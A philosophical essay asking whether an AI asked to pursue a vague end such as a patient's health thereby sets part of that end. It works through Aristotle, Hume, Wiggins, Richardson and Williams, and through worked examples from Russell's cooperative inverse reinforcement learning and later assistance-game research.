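# Whether an AI that specifies our ends also sets them

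## Ends, means and the work of saying what an end is

People often propose that humans should choose the ends and artificial intelligence (AI) should choose only the means. An end here is what someone pursues for its own sake in a given undertaking. This arrangement may work well enough when the end is precise, but many of the ends people care about most, such as health, are vague.

Suppose a patient with a worn-out hip and a weak heart tells an AI system, "Look after my health." Before the AI can choose a treatment, someone has to decide how much length of life, freedom from pain, and the ability to walk and work each matter. A hip replacement might let the patient walk properly again, but with a weak heart it also carries some risk of death. A strong painkiller might end the pain but leave the patient too drowsy to hold down a job. Someone probably also has to weigh sleep, memory and mood,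 and decide whether health next month counts for as much as health in ten years. Medical research can show what each treatment is likely to do, but not how much risk of death this patient would accept to walk properly again, and the best treatment can depend on that.

The patient has said none of this, and most patients haven't worked it out. So the AI either asks the patient or supplies the missing details itself.

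### The division of labor and its appeal

The American psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider set out an early version of this proposal in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He expected that humans would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and judge the results, while machines did the routine work in between. His reason was practical. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs and showing an assistant how to plot them. He admitted that this was a sample of one, and he hoped he wasn't typical. But he also noticed that he chose problems largely by how easy the clerical work would be, so a machine that did that work would leave him freer to choose.

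Much of the appeal is the same today. Humans stay in charge and ask the AI only for skill, which it may have far more of than they do. A patient doesn't need to understand cardiology to know that she wants to see her grandchildren grow up. The arrangement also seems to limit the AI to work that others can check, since people can tell whether a drug reduces pain.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin described the same attraction on the scale of a whole society. He wrote that where people agree on ends, the only questions left concern means, and "experts or machines" can settle those as engineers or doctors settle their arguments. Berlin was not recommending this. He thought that people do disagree about the ends of life, and that political theory exists because they do. But people can easily think they agree on ends when they don't. Two doctors may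 both want a patient to be healthy and still give opposite advice about her hip, because one is thinking of how long she will live and the other of how well she will walk. They agree on the word "health," so their argument looks technical, but more data on surgery might not end it.

Licklider saw part of the difficulty when he compared instructions to computers with instructions to people. The computers of his day needed every step laid down, whereas instructions to people, he pointed out, name a goal and supply a criterion by which the person can tell when the job is done. "Look after my health" names a goal but leaves out the criterion. Licklider gave humans the job of determining the criteria as well as setting the goals, whereas the usual slogan about ends and means mentions only the goals. He was also less strict than the slogan. He wanted computers to help people formulate their problems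 as well as solve them, and he wrote that humans would set the goals "at least in the early years."

### Aristotle's doctor and Hume's account of reason

The idea that practical thinking starts from an end already in place goes back at least to Book 3 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he writes, "We deliberate not about ends but about how to achieve ends." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes the end for granted and works backward, asking what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until he reaches something he can do now. Aristotle compares this to analyzing a geometrical construction, in which the last step discovered is the first to be carried out. If he finds that a step is impossible, the person gives up the search. Aristotle adds that on important questions people distrust their own judgment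 and call in others to help them deliberate, much as the patient does.

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, reached a similar division by a different argument. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reason discovers what is the case and what causes what, and that no such discovery moves anyone who doesn't already care about the effect. Reason is therefore the "slave of the passions," and it can find fault with a passion only when the passion rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Someone who longs for a fruit because of its taste will stop longing for it on learning that it tastes of nothing. Otherwise, no passion is contrary to reason, even that of a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched.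 Hume later gave reason a large part in moral judgment too. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, he says that only reason can teach people what a quality or an action tends to bring about, which is again knowledge of causes and effects.

If an AI takes the place of reason in Hume's account, the result is very close to the proposed division of labor, in which the AI knows what leads to what and humans supply the desires. Philosophers usually use "Humean" for the tidier view that reason has authority over means but not ends. The historical Hume may have been more radical, a consistent skeptic about norms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* points out, the rule that people should take the means to their ends is itself a norm, so such a skeptic would have to give it up too.

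Neither Hume nor Aristotle quite says that people choose their ends. Hume holds that people find themselves with passions, and on one reading of Aristotle, they find themselves with a nature. The political theorist Daniela Cammack argues in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends* (2013) that for Aristotle the ultimate ends of human life lie outside anyone's power to choose. She relies partly on his remark that people wish to be healthy but choose the things that will make them healthy. So the division of labor borrows from both philosophers the idea that the end is in place before the search for means begins, and adds the requirement that a human must have put it there.

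The doctor example also doesn't solve the patient's problem. A doctor who never asks whether to heal may still have to ask what would count as healing a patient with this hip and this heart. Whether that question is about the end or the means depends on what "means" covers.

### Causal means and constituents

"Means" covers two different relations, which the philosopher David Wiggins distinguished in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980), an essay on Aristotle. A causal means brings about an end but is not part of it. Wiggins's example is a drug that a person takes to relieve pain. A constituent, he wrote, "counts in itself as the partial or total realization of the end." Being able to walk, for example, may be a constituent of a person's health.

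As a rough test, something is part of an end, and not only a means to it, if anything would be missing were the end to come about without it. If a patient's pain had stopped by itself, she would have lost nothing by never taking the drug. But suppose she has a strong heart and no pain but cannot walk. If walking is part of what health is for her, some of her health is missing, however healthy she is in other ways.

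Philosophers often use "means" for both relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts flicking a switch as a means to lighting a room, and playing one measure of a sonata as a means to playing the sonata. The usage does no harm with sonatas, because the composer has already decided which measures belong. Nobody has already decided what this patient's health consists of, so whoever lists its constituents may be helping to set the end, which makes the division of labor look doubtful.

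The same ambiguity has divided Aristotle's readers for a couple of generations. The phrase that translators render as "means" is more literally "things toward the end," or what contributes to it. Wiggins, Martha Nussbaum, Terence Irwin and others have taken it to cover an end's constituents as well as its causal means, so that a person who settles what an end consists in is deliberating about what contributes to it. They had a good motive for this reading, because Aristotle thought that a flourishing life consists of goods such as health, friendship and virtue. If nobody could deliberate about those, he would seem to leave people's deepest ends to mere desire, as Hume did.

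Cammack thinks this reading gets Aristotle wrong. She argues that if deliberating about what conduces to the end already includes deciding what counts as the end, then "deliberating about the end" no longer means anything, and a distinction that Aristotle repeats in several works disappears. She also observes that when he inquires into what an end is, he avoids the Greek verb for deliberating and uses words for searching and defining. This is decent evidence about his vocabulary, but it doesn't show that saying what an end consists in is idle or irrational. Cammack doesn't claim that it is, since she thinks people do reason about what an end consists in, but that this reasoning isn't called deliberation.

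The two readings differ on how an AI comes to decide what a patient's health consists in. On Wiggins's reading, an AI that takes over whatever conduces to health also takes over the question of what health consists in. On Cammack's reading, answering that question is a separate piece of thinking, so an arrangement that mentions only ends and means assigns it to nobody, and an AI that has to act will answer it by default.

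### Choosing an end, specifying it and finding means to it

Specification makes a vague end definite enough to act on by stating what counts as achieving it. In an example from Nussbaum that Cammack discusses, a person specifies one component of health as running two miles five times a week, except in heavy rain. A specification can also include how much one constituent of an end matters relative to another, as the patient's would have to do for walking and length of life. Philosophers disagree about how specification works and what makes one specification better than another, but the need for it is easier to agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of wanting to succeed in a career and wanting to be loyal to one's friends. A person whose aims are this vague cannot yet look for means to them or rank possible outcomes by how well they serve them, because she has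 not settled what would serve them.

Delegated specification means leaving some or all of this work to an AI that someone has asked to pursue the end. The patient delegates all of it if she says "look after my health" and nothing more. If she adds "but I must be able to go on working," she has done some of the work herself. People will often delegate without noticing that there was anything to decide.

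Authorship is the relation to an end that makes it a person's own, rather than one she merely carries out or lives under. When the end belongs to a city or a country, authorship makes it the public's own. Philosophers disagree about what the relation consists in, for instance about whether it is enough that the person approves of the end once she has it.

These terms let us distinguish three tasks. Choosing an end is deciding to pursue it. The patient does this when she decides to attend to her health this winter instead of finishing the book she is writing. She may want her health partly so that she can write later, but it is still the end of this undertaking because it is what she has asked the AI to pursue. Specifying the end is saying what her health will consist in and how much each part matters. Finding means is working out which drugs, operations or exercises will produce the result.

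People run these tasks together because the same sentence can belong to any of them. "Walk for half an hour every day" may be advice about means, if the point is to strengthen the heart, or part of a specification, if a daily walk is part of being well for this person. A stranger reading the AI's plan could not tell which. One way to find out is to imagine a pill that does everything for the heart that walking does. Walking is a constituent of the end if the advice would still stand, and a causal means if it would not.

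Mistakes in the two tasks also become apparent in different ways. When an AI errs about means, the treatment fails, and an examination or a blood test may show it. When it specifies the end badly, the treatment can work as predicted and still leave the patient with a longer life of a kind she didn't want. No blood test would show that mistake, and the patient herself might not notice it for years, particularly if the AI's reports describe her progress in the terms the AI chose.

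Under the proposed division of labor, humans choose the end and AI finds the means. The dispute is about specifying the end, and it raises a weaker and a stronger question. The weaker question is whether an AI that specifies a vague end thereby sets part of it, or only works out what the person already wanted. The stronger question is whether the division of labor breaks down once an AI has set part of an end. Someone might answer yes to the weaker question and no to the stronger one, arguing that the end is still the patient's because the AI settled only details, or because she could have refused the plan.

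## The case that specifying an end is setting it

One argument that an AI sets part of an end by specifying it has five steps. The steps below use the example of the patient who has told an AI system only "Look after my health."

1. Her request doesn't settle what would count as achieving the end.
2. Nobody can choose means to the end until someone settles that.
3. Settling it is not means-end reasoning. To compare two means, one asks which of them serves the end better, but nobody can tell from the vague end alone which version of health serves health better.
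4. So whoever settles it decides part of what the treatment will pursue for its own sake.
5. In this case the AI settles it.

If all five are true, the AI has set part of the patient's end. The argument doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes or meaning harm, and it would apply equally to a human doctor who got the same request and asked no questions.

### Two treatments for one patient

Suppose the AI finds two treatments and, for simplicity, that the medical forecasts are certain. Treatment A would give the patient 12 more years at a quality of 0.6, and treatment B would give her 9 more years at 0.9, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state no better than being dead.

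If her health means only how long she lives, A is better, by 12 years to 9. Health economists often multiply each year by its quality to get quality-adjusted life years. A then comes to 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 and B to 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, so B is better. But the 0.6 is a judgment about how bad it is to live with whatever A leaves her with, such as a hip that hurts on stairs. If she rates that life above 8.1 ÷ 12 = 0.675, A is better. At 0.69, for example, A is slightly ahead if distant years count as much as next year, but B is ahead if she discounts future years at 3 percent a year.

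| What counts as her health | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years lived | 12 | 9 | A |
| Quality-adjusted years, A rated 0.6 | 7.2 | 8.1 | B |
| Quality-adjusted years, A rated 0.69 | 8.28 | 8.1 | A |
| The same, discounted at 3 percent a year | about 6.9 | about 7.0 | B |

Every row uses the same forecasts of how long she will live and in what condition. The rows differ in their assumptions about how much quality of life counts, how bad a painful hip is and how much the future matters, none of which her request specifies.

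The request still rules out some options. If a treatment C gave her 8 years at 0.5, it would do worse than both A and B in every row, and the AI could reject it without deciding anything about what health is. If A offered 12 years at 0.9, it would do best in every row, and the AI could choose it without deciding anything about health either. So a vague end leaves something unsettled only for some sets of options.

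Outside the clinic, people do give contrary orders under the same principle. *Pandemics and the precautionary principle* (Nordgren, 2023) discusses the Swedish Corona Commission, which reviewed the country's response to COVID-19. The Commission thought Sweden should have followed the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers act against a threat without waiting for better information. As Nordgren interprets the Commission, this would have meant closing restaurants and shopping centers and banning entry to the country, all temporarily. The Commission was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary, but many other countries locked down and gave precaution as their reason.

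A single word can be just as open to interpretation. *On value compatibility*, a paper on distributing health care in a pandemic, lists seven things that equality might mean there, from equal spending per person to equal health. Keeping sick people well costs more, so an official who spends the same on everyone will leave some people much less healthy than others. An official told only to treat people equally could not draw up a budget.

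### A transit system that nobody could start building

The need to settle the end before choosing means is easiest to see in a construction project. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, a guided transport system. French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, put around half a billion francs into it in the 1970s and 1980s. The traveler would go to a station, sit down, punch in a destination and read the newspaper until the seat got there, with no transfers or stops on the way. A commuter who spends hours in traffic might well say that somebody should build it. Millgram thinks the right reply is "build what?", because the description is too indefinite for a supplier to bid on even one part. Someone has to design the system first, and that includes deciding what they want, such as how long a traveler may wait for a seat and how much a trip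 may cost. The commuter probably hadn't thought about either.

The patient is in much the same position as the commuter, but the claim that means must wait until the end is specified is a little too strong. Design work costs money too, and a government can hire engineers and survey passengers before it knows exactly what to build. Similarly, the AI can book the patient a heart scan or advise her to stop smoking, because these help on almost any view of what her health consists in. The claim holds for options like A and B, where either choice favors one version of her health over another.

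An AI could also pick A or B without any view about health. It might copy what doctors usually prescribe, or choose at random. On Wiggins's reading of Aristotle, a self-indulgent man's choices reveal his mistaken idea of the end of life. One might hope to infer an AI's idea of health from its prescriptions in the same way, but a single prescription won't be enough. Choosing B fits with counting quality-adjusted years, but it also fits with caring only about whether the patient can work. A long run of prescriptions would narrow this down. If they followed no pattern, it would be fairer to say that the patient got a treatment without anyone having specified what health meant for her.

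### Why specifying an end is not finding means to it

An AI can compare two painkillers by how much pain each relieves, because everyone involved already knows what pain relief is. It can't compare two specifications of health, such as length of life and number of quality-adjusted years, in the same way. To judge which contains more health, it would need a measure of health, and that is what a specification supplies. Each specification comes out best by its own measure, and knowing that the patient wants "health" doesn't help to choose between the measures.

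The philosopher Aurel Kolnai took an extreme position in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), whose title reverses Aristotle's remark. According to Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Kolnai held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, working out what causes what is theoretical reasoning, as it is in a laboratory, even when someone wants the effect. If Kolnai was right, an AI that only found means wouldn't be doing any practical reasoning. All the practical reasoning in the patient's case would be in the part she left out.

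Wiggins is more moderate. He accepts that people reason about causal means, and he takes Aristotle to hold that discovering and specifying the end is also "an intellectual problem" and belongs to practical wisdom. On this view, a person can specify an end such as health well or badly, and doing it well takes more than noticing what she wants. Wiggins adds that, for Aristotle, people wish for the good because they think it good, rather than the other way around.

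Sylvan gives a more everyday example. Someone who wants to respect a housemate's privacy thinks about what that involves, and decides to knock and wait for an answer before going in. Knocking is what respecting the housemate's privacy amounts to on this occasion, rather than a way to bring about that respect a moment later. She has reasoned from a general intention to a more specific one, and Sylvan argues that calling the knock a means misdescribes her thinking.

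Sylvan cites Candace Vogler as holding the contrary view. She counts both finding causes and tracing how parts make up a whole as calculation about means. But calling a specification a means doesn't give the AI a new way to choose between A and B.

### When one end specifies another

Not everything counts as a specification of health, and *Specifying ends* (Richardson 1994) gives the most exact account of what does. Richardson treats specification as a relation between two ends or norms, and as an alternative to both deducing an action from a rule and looking for means. Nordgren lists the conditions for specification that Richardson set out in a 1990 article. These conditions apply to norms, so it helps to write the patient's end as one: "Generally, do what keeps her healthy."

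The word "generally" matters because Richardson thinks people can specify only norms that hold for most actions, not norms that hold without exception. The patient's norm can be specified, since she wouldn't want to give up every dinner with friends for slightly lower blood pressure. If she had meant her request absolutely, no one could have added "but not by an operation that is likely to kill her."

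The original norm and its specification must also be of the same type. "She may skip her exercises on Sundays" is a permission, so it doesn't specify a requirement to keep her healthy, even if it is sensible advice. The specification must also add relevant detail, such as what is to happen, when, by what means and by whom. "Keep her able to walk to the shops for the next ten years, without open-heart surgery, under her own doctor" adds one of each. The detail added in "Keep her healthy in a house with an even number" has nothing to do with health.

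The specified norm must meet a further condition to count as a version of the original. If both norms are made absolute, so that they cover every action, then anything that meets the specified norm must also meet the original. "Keep her well enough to walk to the shops" passes, since whatever does that also does something for her health. "Keep her rich" fails, because a person can be rich and very ill. "Keep her alive as long as possible" is a harder case, because a hospital could do that by keeping her unconscious on a ventilator for years, which few people would call healthy. That norm probably needs an extra clause, such as "awake and not in great pain," before it specifies health at all.

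Richardson's other conditions are that people reach a specification by rational deliberation, which excludes tossing a coin, and that they leave it open to revision by further deliberation. If the patient finds after a year that she minds pain less than she expected and boredom more, she can revise her specification of health. The treatment may be harder to reverse, since surgeons can't restore her original hip.

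Once the years-only version has its extra clause, an AI could choose A under one specification and B under another, and both specifications could meet every condition. The conditions separate specifications of health from other norms without selecting one of those specifications, as the five-step argument requires. A critic could also use them to argue that an AI that writes a specification has perhaps set nothing new, since Nordgren stresses that a specification is not a new norm. But the doctors can treat the patient under only one of these specifications, and both are versions of what she asked for. Her request for health therefore doesn't explain why she is getting nine good years and not twelve worse ones. If anything about her explains it, it must be something other than that request.

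### Ranking specifications by the patient's other desires

A follower of Hume would say that there usually is something else, because nobody has only one desire. The patient also wants to keep her job and to see her granddaughter graduate from university. Even if she can't use reason to work out what to want, she can use it to see that satisfying one desire would frustrate others she cares about more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose desire for leisure would get in the way of professional success. If the granddaughter will graduate in ten years, the patient will be there with A but not with B. The AI may therefore be able to choose A without deciding anything on her behalf, as long as it knows what she wants and how strongly.

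Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, suggests a way to find that out. Instrumentalism is another name for the Humean view of reason. On Fehige's account, a person desires something, roughly, if picturing it fully and vividly would please her, and the more it would please her, the stronger the desire. So the patient could picture twelve years with a bad hip, then nine with a good one, and notice which pleases her more. She might find the answer obvious. If so, an AI that acts on it has found out something about her without setting her end.

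This is a good reply, and it weakens the five-step argument somewhat. Nobody can rank the specifications by the vague end alone, but a person's other desires will often determine a ranking. It is hard to say how often, because this can fail in several ways.

The patient's other desires may be as vague as her desire for health. If she wants to be a good grandmother, someone has to specify what that involves before it can favor A or B. Her desires may also fail to rank the two options. In its maximizing form, Hume's view is that a rational person does whatever best advances all her ends taken together. This assumes that her preferences are complete, so that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that assumptions of this kind may be less innocent than they look. The patient may have no answer when asked whether three more years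 of life are worth a permanent limp. That doesn't have to mean she is indifferent. If she were, adding a month of life to the option with the limp should make her prefer it, and it may not.

It is also unclear which desires count. Some philosophers count only what a person wants at the time of choosing, and others count everything she will want over her life. The patient may care little at 66 about the years after 75 but want them badly by the time she is 74.

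Fehige acknowledges that his test also leaves some details unsettled. The patient might be in a terrible mood or half asleep when she pictures the outcomes, or so used to her comfortable flat that the thought of it no longer pleases her. He writes that such cases "call for legislation," and that philosophers can adjust the details to suit the job they want the concept of desire to do. An AI that used the test on a real patient would have to settle such details by choosing when to ask, perhaps before or after her morning painkiller, and how to describe the limp, and either choice could change her answer.

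Millgram doubts that present desires deserve so much authority. In *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, an interview, he says that adults learn what matters by being disappointed or pleasantly surprised, and he recommends trying out parts of something big before committing to the whole. The patient could take the strong painkiller for a week to see whether she minds the drowsiness, but she can't try out the last three years of treatment A.

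### Fitting several ends together

Richardson also looks to a person's other ends, but he doesn't treat them as fixed. In his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), he argued that to avoid specifying an end arbitrarily, a person should choose the specification that fits best with all her ends.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that people can rationally resolve a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to a third that is more general and better supported than either. A patient choosing between living longer and being able to walk could appeal to quality-adjusted life years, if she accepted them. Richardson thinks she can decide without such a third consideration. She can "prune and adjust" her ends, both general and particular, until they support one another.

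Perhaps the patient mainly wants to see her granddaughter grow up, and thought of the university graduation because it is the obvious occasion. If seeing the girl finish school in seven years would be enough, treatment B allows that and also lets the patient keep working, so nobody has to say whether family matters more than work.

Richardson applied the method to much harder cases. *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation* retells one in which the parents of a severely malformed newborn ask the doctors to let the child die by withholding nutrition and hydration. It is generally wrong to kill innocent people, and doctors should generally respect parents' reasonable choices about their children and act in the best interest of their patients. If these norms were absolute, the doctors might be unable to act without breaking one. Because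 each holds only generally, the doctors can try to resolve the conflict by qualifying one or more of them.

More than one set of ends can fit together, however. The patient might hold on to the university graduation, cut her work down to mornings and choose A, and those ends may fit together just as well. Richardson doesn't think a standard of coherence settles her choice in such a case, because the patient can respecify what coherence requires too. The deliberator keeps "reflective sovereignty," as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. That is reassuring while the patient is deliberating, but when she hands the job to an AI, the AI becomes the deliberator. To make her ends fit together, it also has to decide what she wants from work and what counts as seeing a child grow up. If its only information about her is that she wants to be healthy, it has no other ends to fit the specification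 to.

Richardson's answer to the Humean creates a problem for anyone who uses him to argue that AI sets ends. The Humean admits that people deliberate about ends but calls this a "purely verbal victory," because such deliberation can't be rational. The better Richardson's answer, the more a specification looks like something an AI could work out correctly from the patient's ends, much as it works out a dose. So the five-step argument is strongest for open choices, where the patient's wants and commitments don't favor one specification over another even after full deliberation. If deliberation does favor one, there is a good case that an AI that follows it hasn't set any end.

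### What the AI would have decided

Even when a choice is open, making an instruction more definite doesn't always add to the end. "Take the tablets in the morning" is more definite than "take the tablets," but nobody pursues morning tablets for their own sake. But an AI that chooses B because it counts quality has decided that nine years of easy walking are worth more than twelve years without it. If the patient pursues her health for its own sake, that is now part of what she is pursuing. If she wanted her health only to finish her book, both treatments would be causal means to a finished book, and the AI would only have to judge which was more likely to get it finished.

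The division of labor requires a human to have put the end in place, and no human put this part of it there. That is true even if, as someone may object, an AI with no view about health decides nothing, just as a coin decides nothing.

Whether the AI settles the matter depends on how people use it. The patient might say more, the AI might ask her, or someone may have settled it before she typed anything. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, observes that institutions translate their purposes into rubrics, eligibility rules, prompts and optimization targets, which AI systems then work within. If a hospital sets its system to maximize quality-adjusted years, with a painful hip rated at 0.6, then people other than the patient have specified what counts as health for her, and have in effect chosen B for everyone in her position.

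Yao also gives a careful recent statement of the division of labor. He imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once people have specified the goals and constraints, but has no rightful authority to decide which purposes should govern. He uses this idealization to test whether learning would still matter if AI no longer failed at its tasks. With an end like health, most of the difficulty is in specifying the goals, which he assumes people have already done.

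### From part of an end to the whole division

So when the patient leaves a choice open and the AI makes it, the AI sets part of her end. She still set the rest, because she chose to attend to her health rather than something else, and that choice was enough to rule out treatment C. Someone could accept all of this and still believe in the division of labor, on the grounds that the AI's part is minor, just as a couple have still planned their own wedding if the florist picked the ribbon.

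To conclude that the division breaks down, we would also need to know how much the patient left open and how much depended on it. One can be large when the other is small. Suppose the AI had to choose between 9 years at a quality of 0.9 and 9.1 years at 0.89. The same choice between length and quality would be open, but hardly anyone would mind which option the AI picked. More depends on the choice between A and B. If years are what matter and the AI picks B, the patient loses 3 of 12 years, or a quarter. If quality-adjusted years are what matter and it picks A, she loses 0.9 of 8.1, or a ninth. By contrast, a patient who says she would rather die than give up walking may have a great deal at stake but have left very little open.

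Small choices can also add up. An AI that looks after someone's health for ten years will make thousands of them, about sleep, diet and doses. If nearly all of them favor a longer life, she may end up with a life she would never have picked, although no single choice seemed worth asking her about. A critic of the division would need to show that this usually happens when people delegate vague ends, not only when they delegate carelessly.

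Whether the division holds also depends on its purpose. If it is meant to keep humans in charge of the things that matter most to them, it can hold even when an AI makes a fair number of open choices, as long as those choices are minor. But if no part of an end is supposed to come from a machine, one such choice is enough to defeat the division, and that will happen almost as soon as people start asking AI systems for things like health.

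## The case that specification only interprets a human end

Someone who thinks that an AI can specify an end without setting it sees the AI's work as similar to a translator's. A translator chooses every word of the English version of a German letter, and another good translator would choose different words, but the letter writer decided what the letter says. A reader who knows both languages can show where the translator got it wrong. Similarly, the AI supplies details the patient never mentioned, such as being able to walk to the shops for the next ten years, but it is trying to state what she already wants or is committed to, and it has failed if she doesn't want that.

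On this view, specification is interpretation, and the AI has to meet a standard outside itself. Suppose it recommends treatment B, which offers nine good years, because it thinks the patient cares most about walking. If she cares far more about living to see her granddaughter graduate, the AI has made a mistake about her. But if a designer had built the AI to favor walking in every patient, that wish wouldn't count against its answer.

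The fourth step of the argument that AI sets ends is that whoever settles what counts as health decides part of the treatment's goal. The reply is that "settle" can mean "find out" as well as "decide." Someone who looks up a birth certificate settles how old a person is without deciding it. There is already a good case that an AI sets nothing when the patient's other wants favor one specification. A defender of interpretation adds that they do so in more cases than it seems.

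### Williams on what would satisfy a desire

The best philosophical support for this view comes from Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He argues that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve something in her "subjective motivational set." This set includes her desires, which are all that a simple follower of Hume would put in it, and also her loyalties, projects, ways of evaluating things and patterns of emotional reaction. So an AI that interprets what being well means for a patient can use more than a list of her wishes. For example, it can consider that she has visited her sister every Sunday for thirty years.

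Williams thinks deliberation starts from this set and can do much more than find causes. A person can fit two desires together by satisfying one before the other. If they conflict, she can consider which matters more to her, even if no single good is provided by both in different amounts. She can also look for what Williams calls "constitutive solutions," as when she wants to be entertained and decides what would make for an entertaining evening. If she decides on a concert, it is part of the evening rather than a causal means to it, but she reached that decision from a desire she already had. Deciding what health consists in may be similar.

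Another person can sometimes specify someone's end for her, because people can be wrong about their own reasons. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that his bottle of petrol contains gin. The man thinks he has a reason to drink it with tonic, but he doesn't. A friend who takes the bottle away understands his reasons better than he does and hasn't given him a new end. An AI might likewise know that the painkiller a patient asks for would leave her too drowsy to read to her granddaughter.

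Williams also gives an example of where interpretation stops. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams concludes that Owen has no reason to enlist, whatever his family says. An AI would act like Owen's family if it gave the patient twelve years because long lives are good for people, when nothing she cared about favored the extra years.

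In practice, it can be hard to tell interpreting a person's end from imposing one. Williams discusses a person who needs medicine but persistently denies any interest in his health. Others may still say he has a reason to take it, because they think that at some level he must want to be well. They might be right, but an AI that could always say this about its users would never have to admit that it was imposing an end.

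The account helps less when several solutions are equally good. Williams says that having a reason to do something doesn't mean having most reason to do it. Someone who wants to be entertained may have as much reason to invite friends to dinner as to go to a concert. A companion who books the concert for her follows her desire to be entertained, but also chooses how she spends the evening.

Williams adds that there are "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, because imagining something vividly can create a desire or remove one. He welcomes this vagueness, which is probably harmless when a person is thinking about her own life but awkward in a standard for an AI. If picturing a summer in the mountains would make the patient care about walking, and picturing the graduation would make her care about living longer, an AI could choose either treatment and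 claim to have followed her motivations.

### Russell's proposal and the assistance game

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes designing machines to interpret human preferences. Under his principles, a machine's only objective should be to realize those preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and human behavior should be its ultimate source of information about them. People can't always put their values into words, so he wants machines that respond to those values "whatever they are." In an earlier version of the principles, in Scientific American, he wrote that the machine "has no purpose of its own."

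Russell and others had already given the idea a mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which described what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world and a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions. The parameter θ stands for what the human wants. She knows it from the start, and it never changes. The robot doesn't know θ, so it starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches her act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the robot later acts on its own, its best policy is to maximize reward for the average θ under its current beliefs.

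In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose the robot starts with every value of θ equally likely and expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3. When she makes two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. By that estimate, 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 and a mixed batch is worth 50, so it makes the staples.

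The human also has an incentive to make herself understood. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes instead that she always goes for the highest immediate reward. If she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make a mixed batch worth 50. So she does better to give up 0.02 of reward on her own turn to teach the robot what she wants.

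### One update with two meanings of "health"

The same calculation works for the patient if θ has two possible values. Either she wants as many years as possible, provided she is awake and not in great pain, or she wants as many quality-adjusted years as possible, where each year after treatment A counts as 0.6.

The AI begins by giving each meaning a probability of 50 percent. It then watches her refuse a heart drug that would probably lengthen her life but leave her too tired to go out. Suppose a patient who wanted years would refuse the drug 20 percent of the time, and one who wanted quality would refuse it 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants quality-adjusted years becomes

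(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

| | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she wants years | 12 | 9 | A |
| If she wants quality-adjusted years | 7.2 | 8.1 | B |
| AI's average before the refusal | 9.6 | 8.55 | A |
| AI's average after the refusal | 8.16 | 8.28 | B |

Her refusal changes the AI's choice from A to B. If she had taken the drug, the AI would have stayed with A. A defender of interpretation would hope for this result, since two patients who typed the same request would get different treatments because they wanted different things.

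However, the designer, not the patient, supplied the two candidate meanings and the starting probabilities. If her real aim is to finish her book, the AI won't discover it, because that isn't one of the candidates. The designer also decided how to compare rewards across the two meanings. B is the better choice only when the AI is more than about 77 percent sure that she wants quality, and this threshold depends on counting a year under one meaning as equal to a quality-adjusted year under the other. If the designer had instead given one point to the better treatment under each meaning and nothing to the worse one, the threshold would be 50 percent. The patient's choices may not reveal which scale is right, since a patient who wanted quality could refuse the drug under both. So an AI that was 60 percent sure she wanted quality would give her A under the first scale and B under the second.

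The defender can reply that this matters less as the evidence grows. A second refusal of the same kind would raise the probability to about 94 percent, putting B ahead on both scales. Similarly, a translator starts with guesses about an unclear phrase and drops them after reading the rest of the letter.

### Later assistance games

Researchers have since relaxed several assumptions of the 2016 model. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduces the computation needed to solve the model and drops the assumption that the human acts rationally. The reduction is possible because the human in the model has full information, including about what she wants.

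In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The assistant could not see the plan for the house. The game had more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier researchers had worked with fewer than 20. In one case the assistant built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others. Participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

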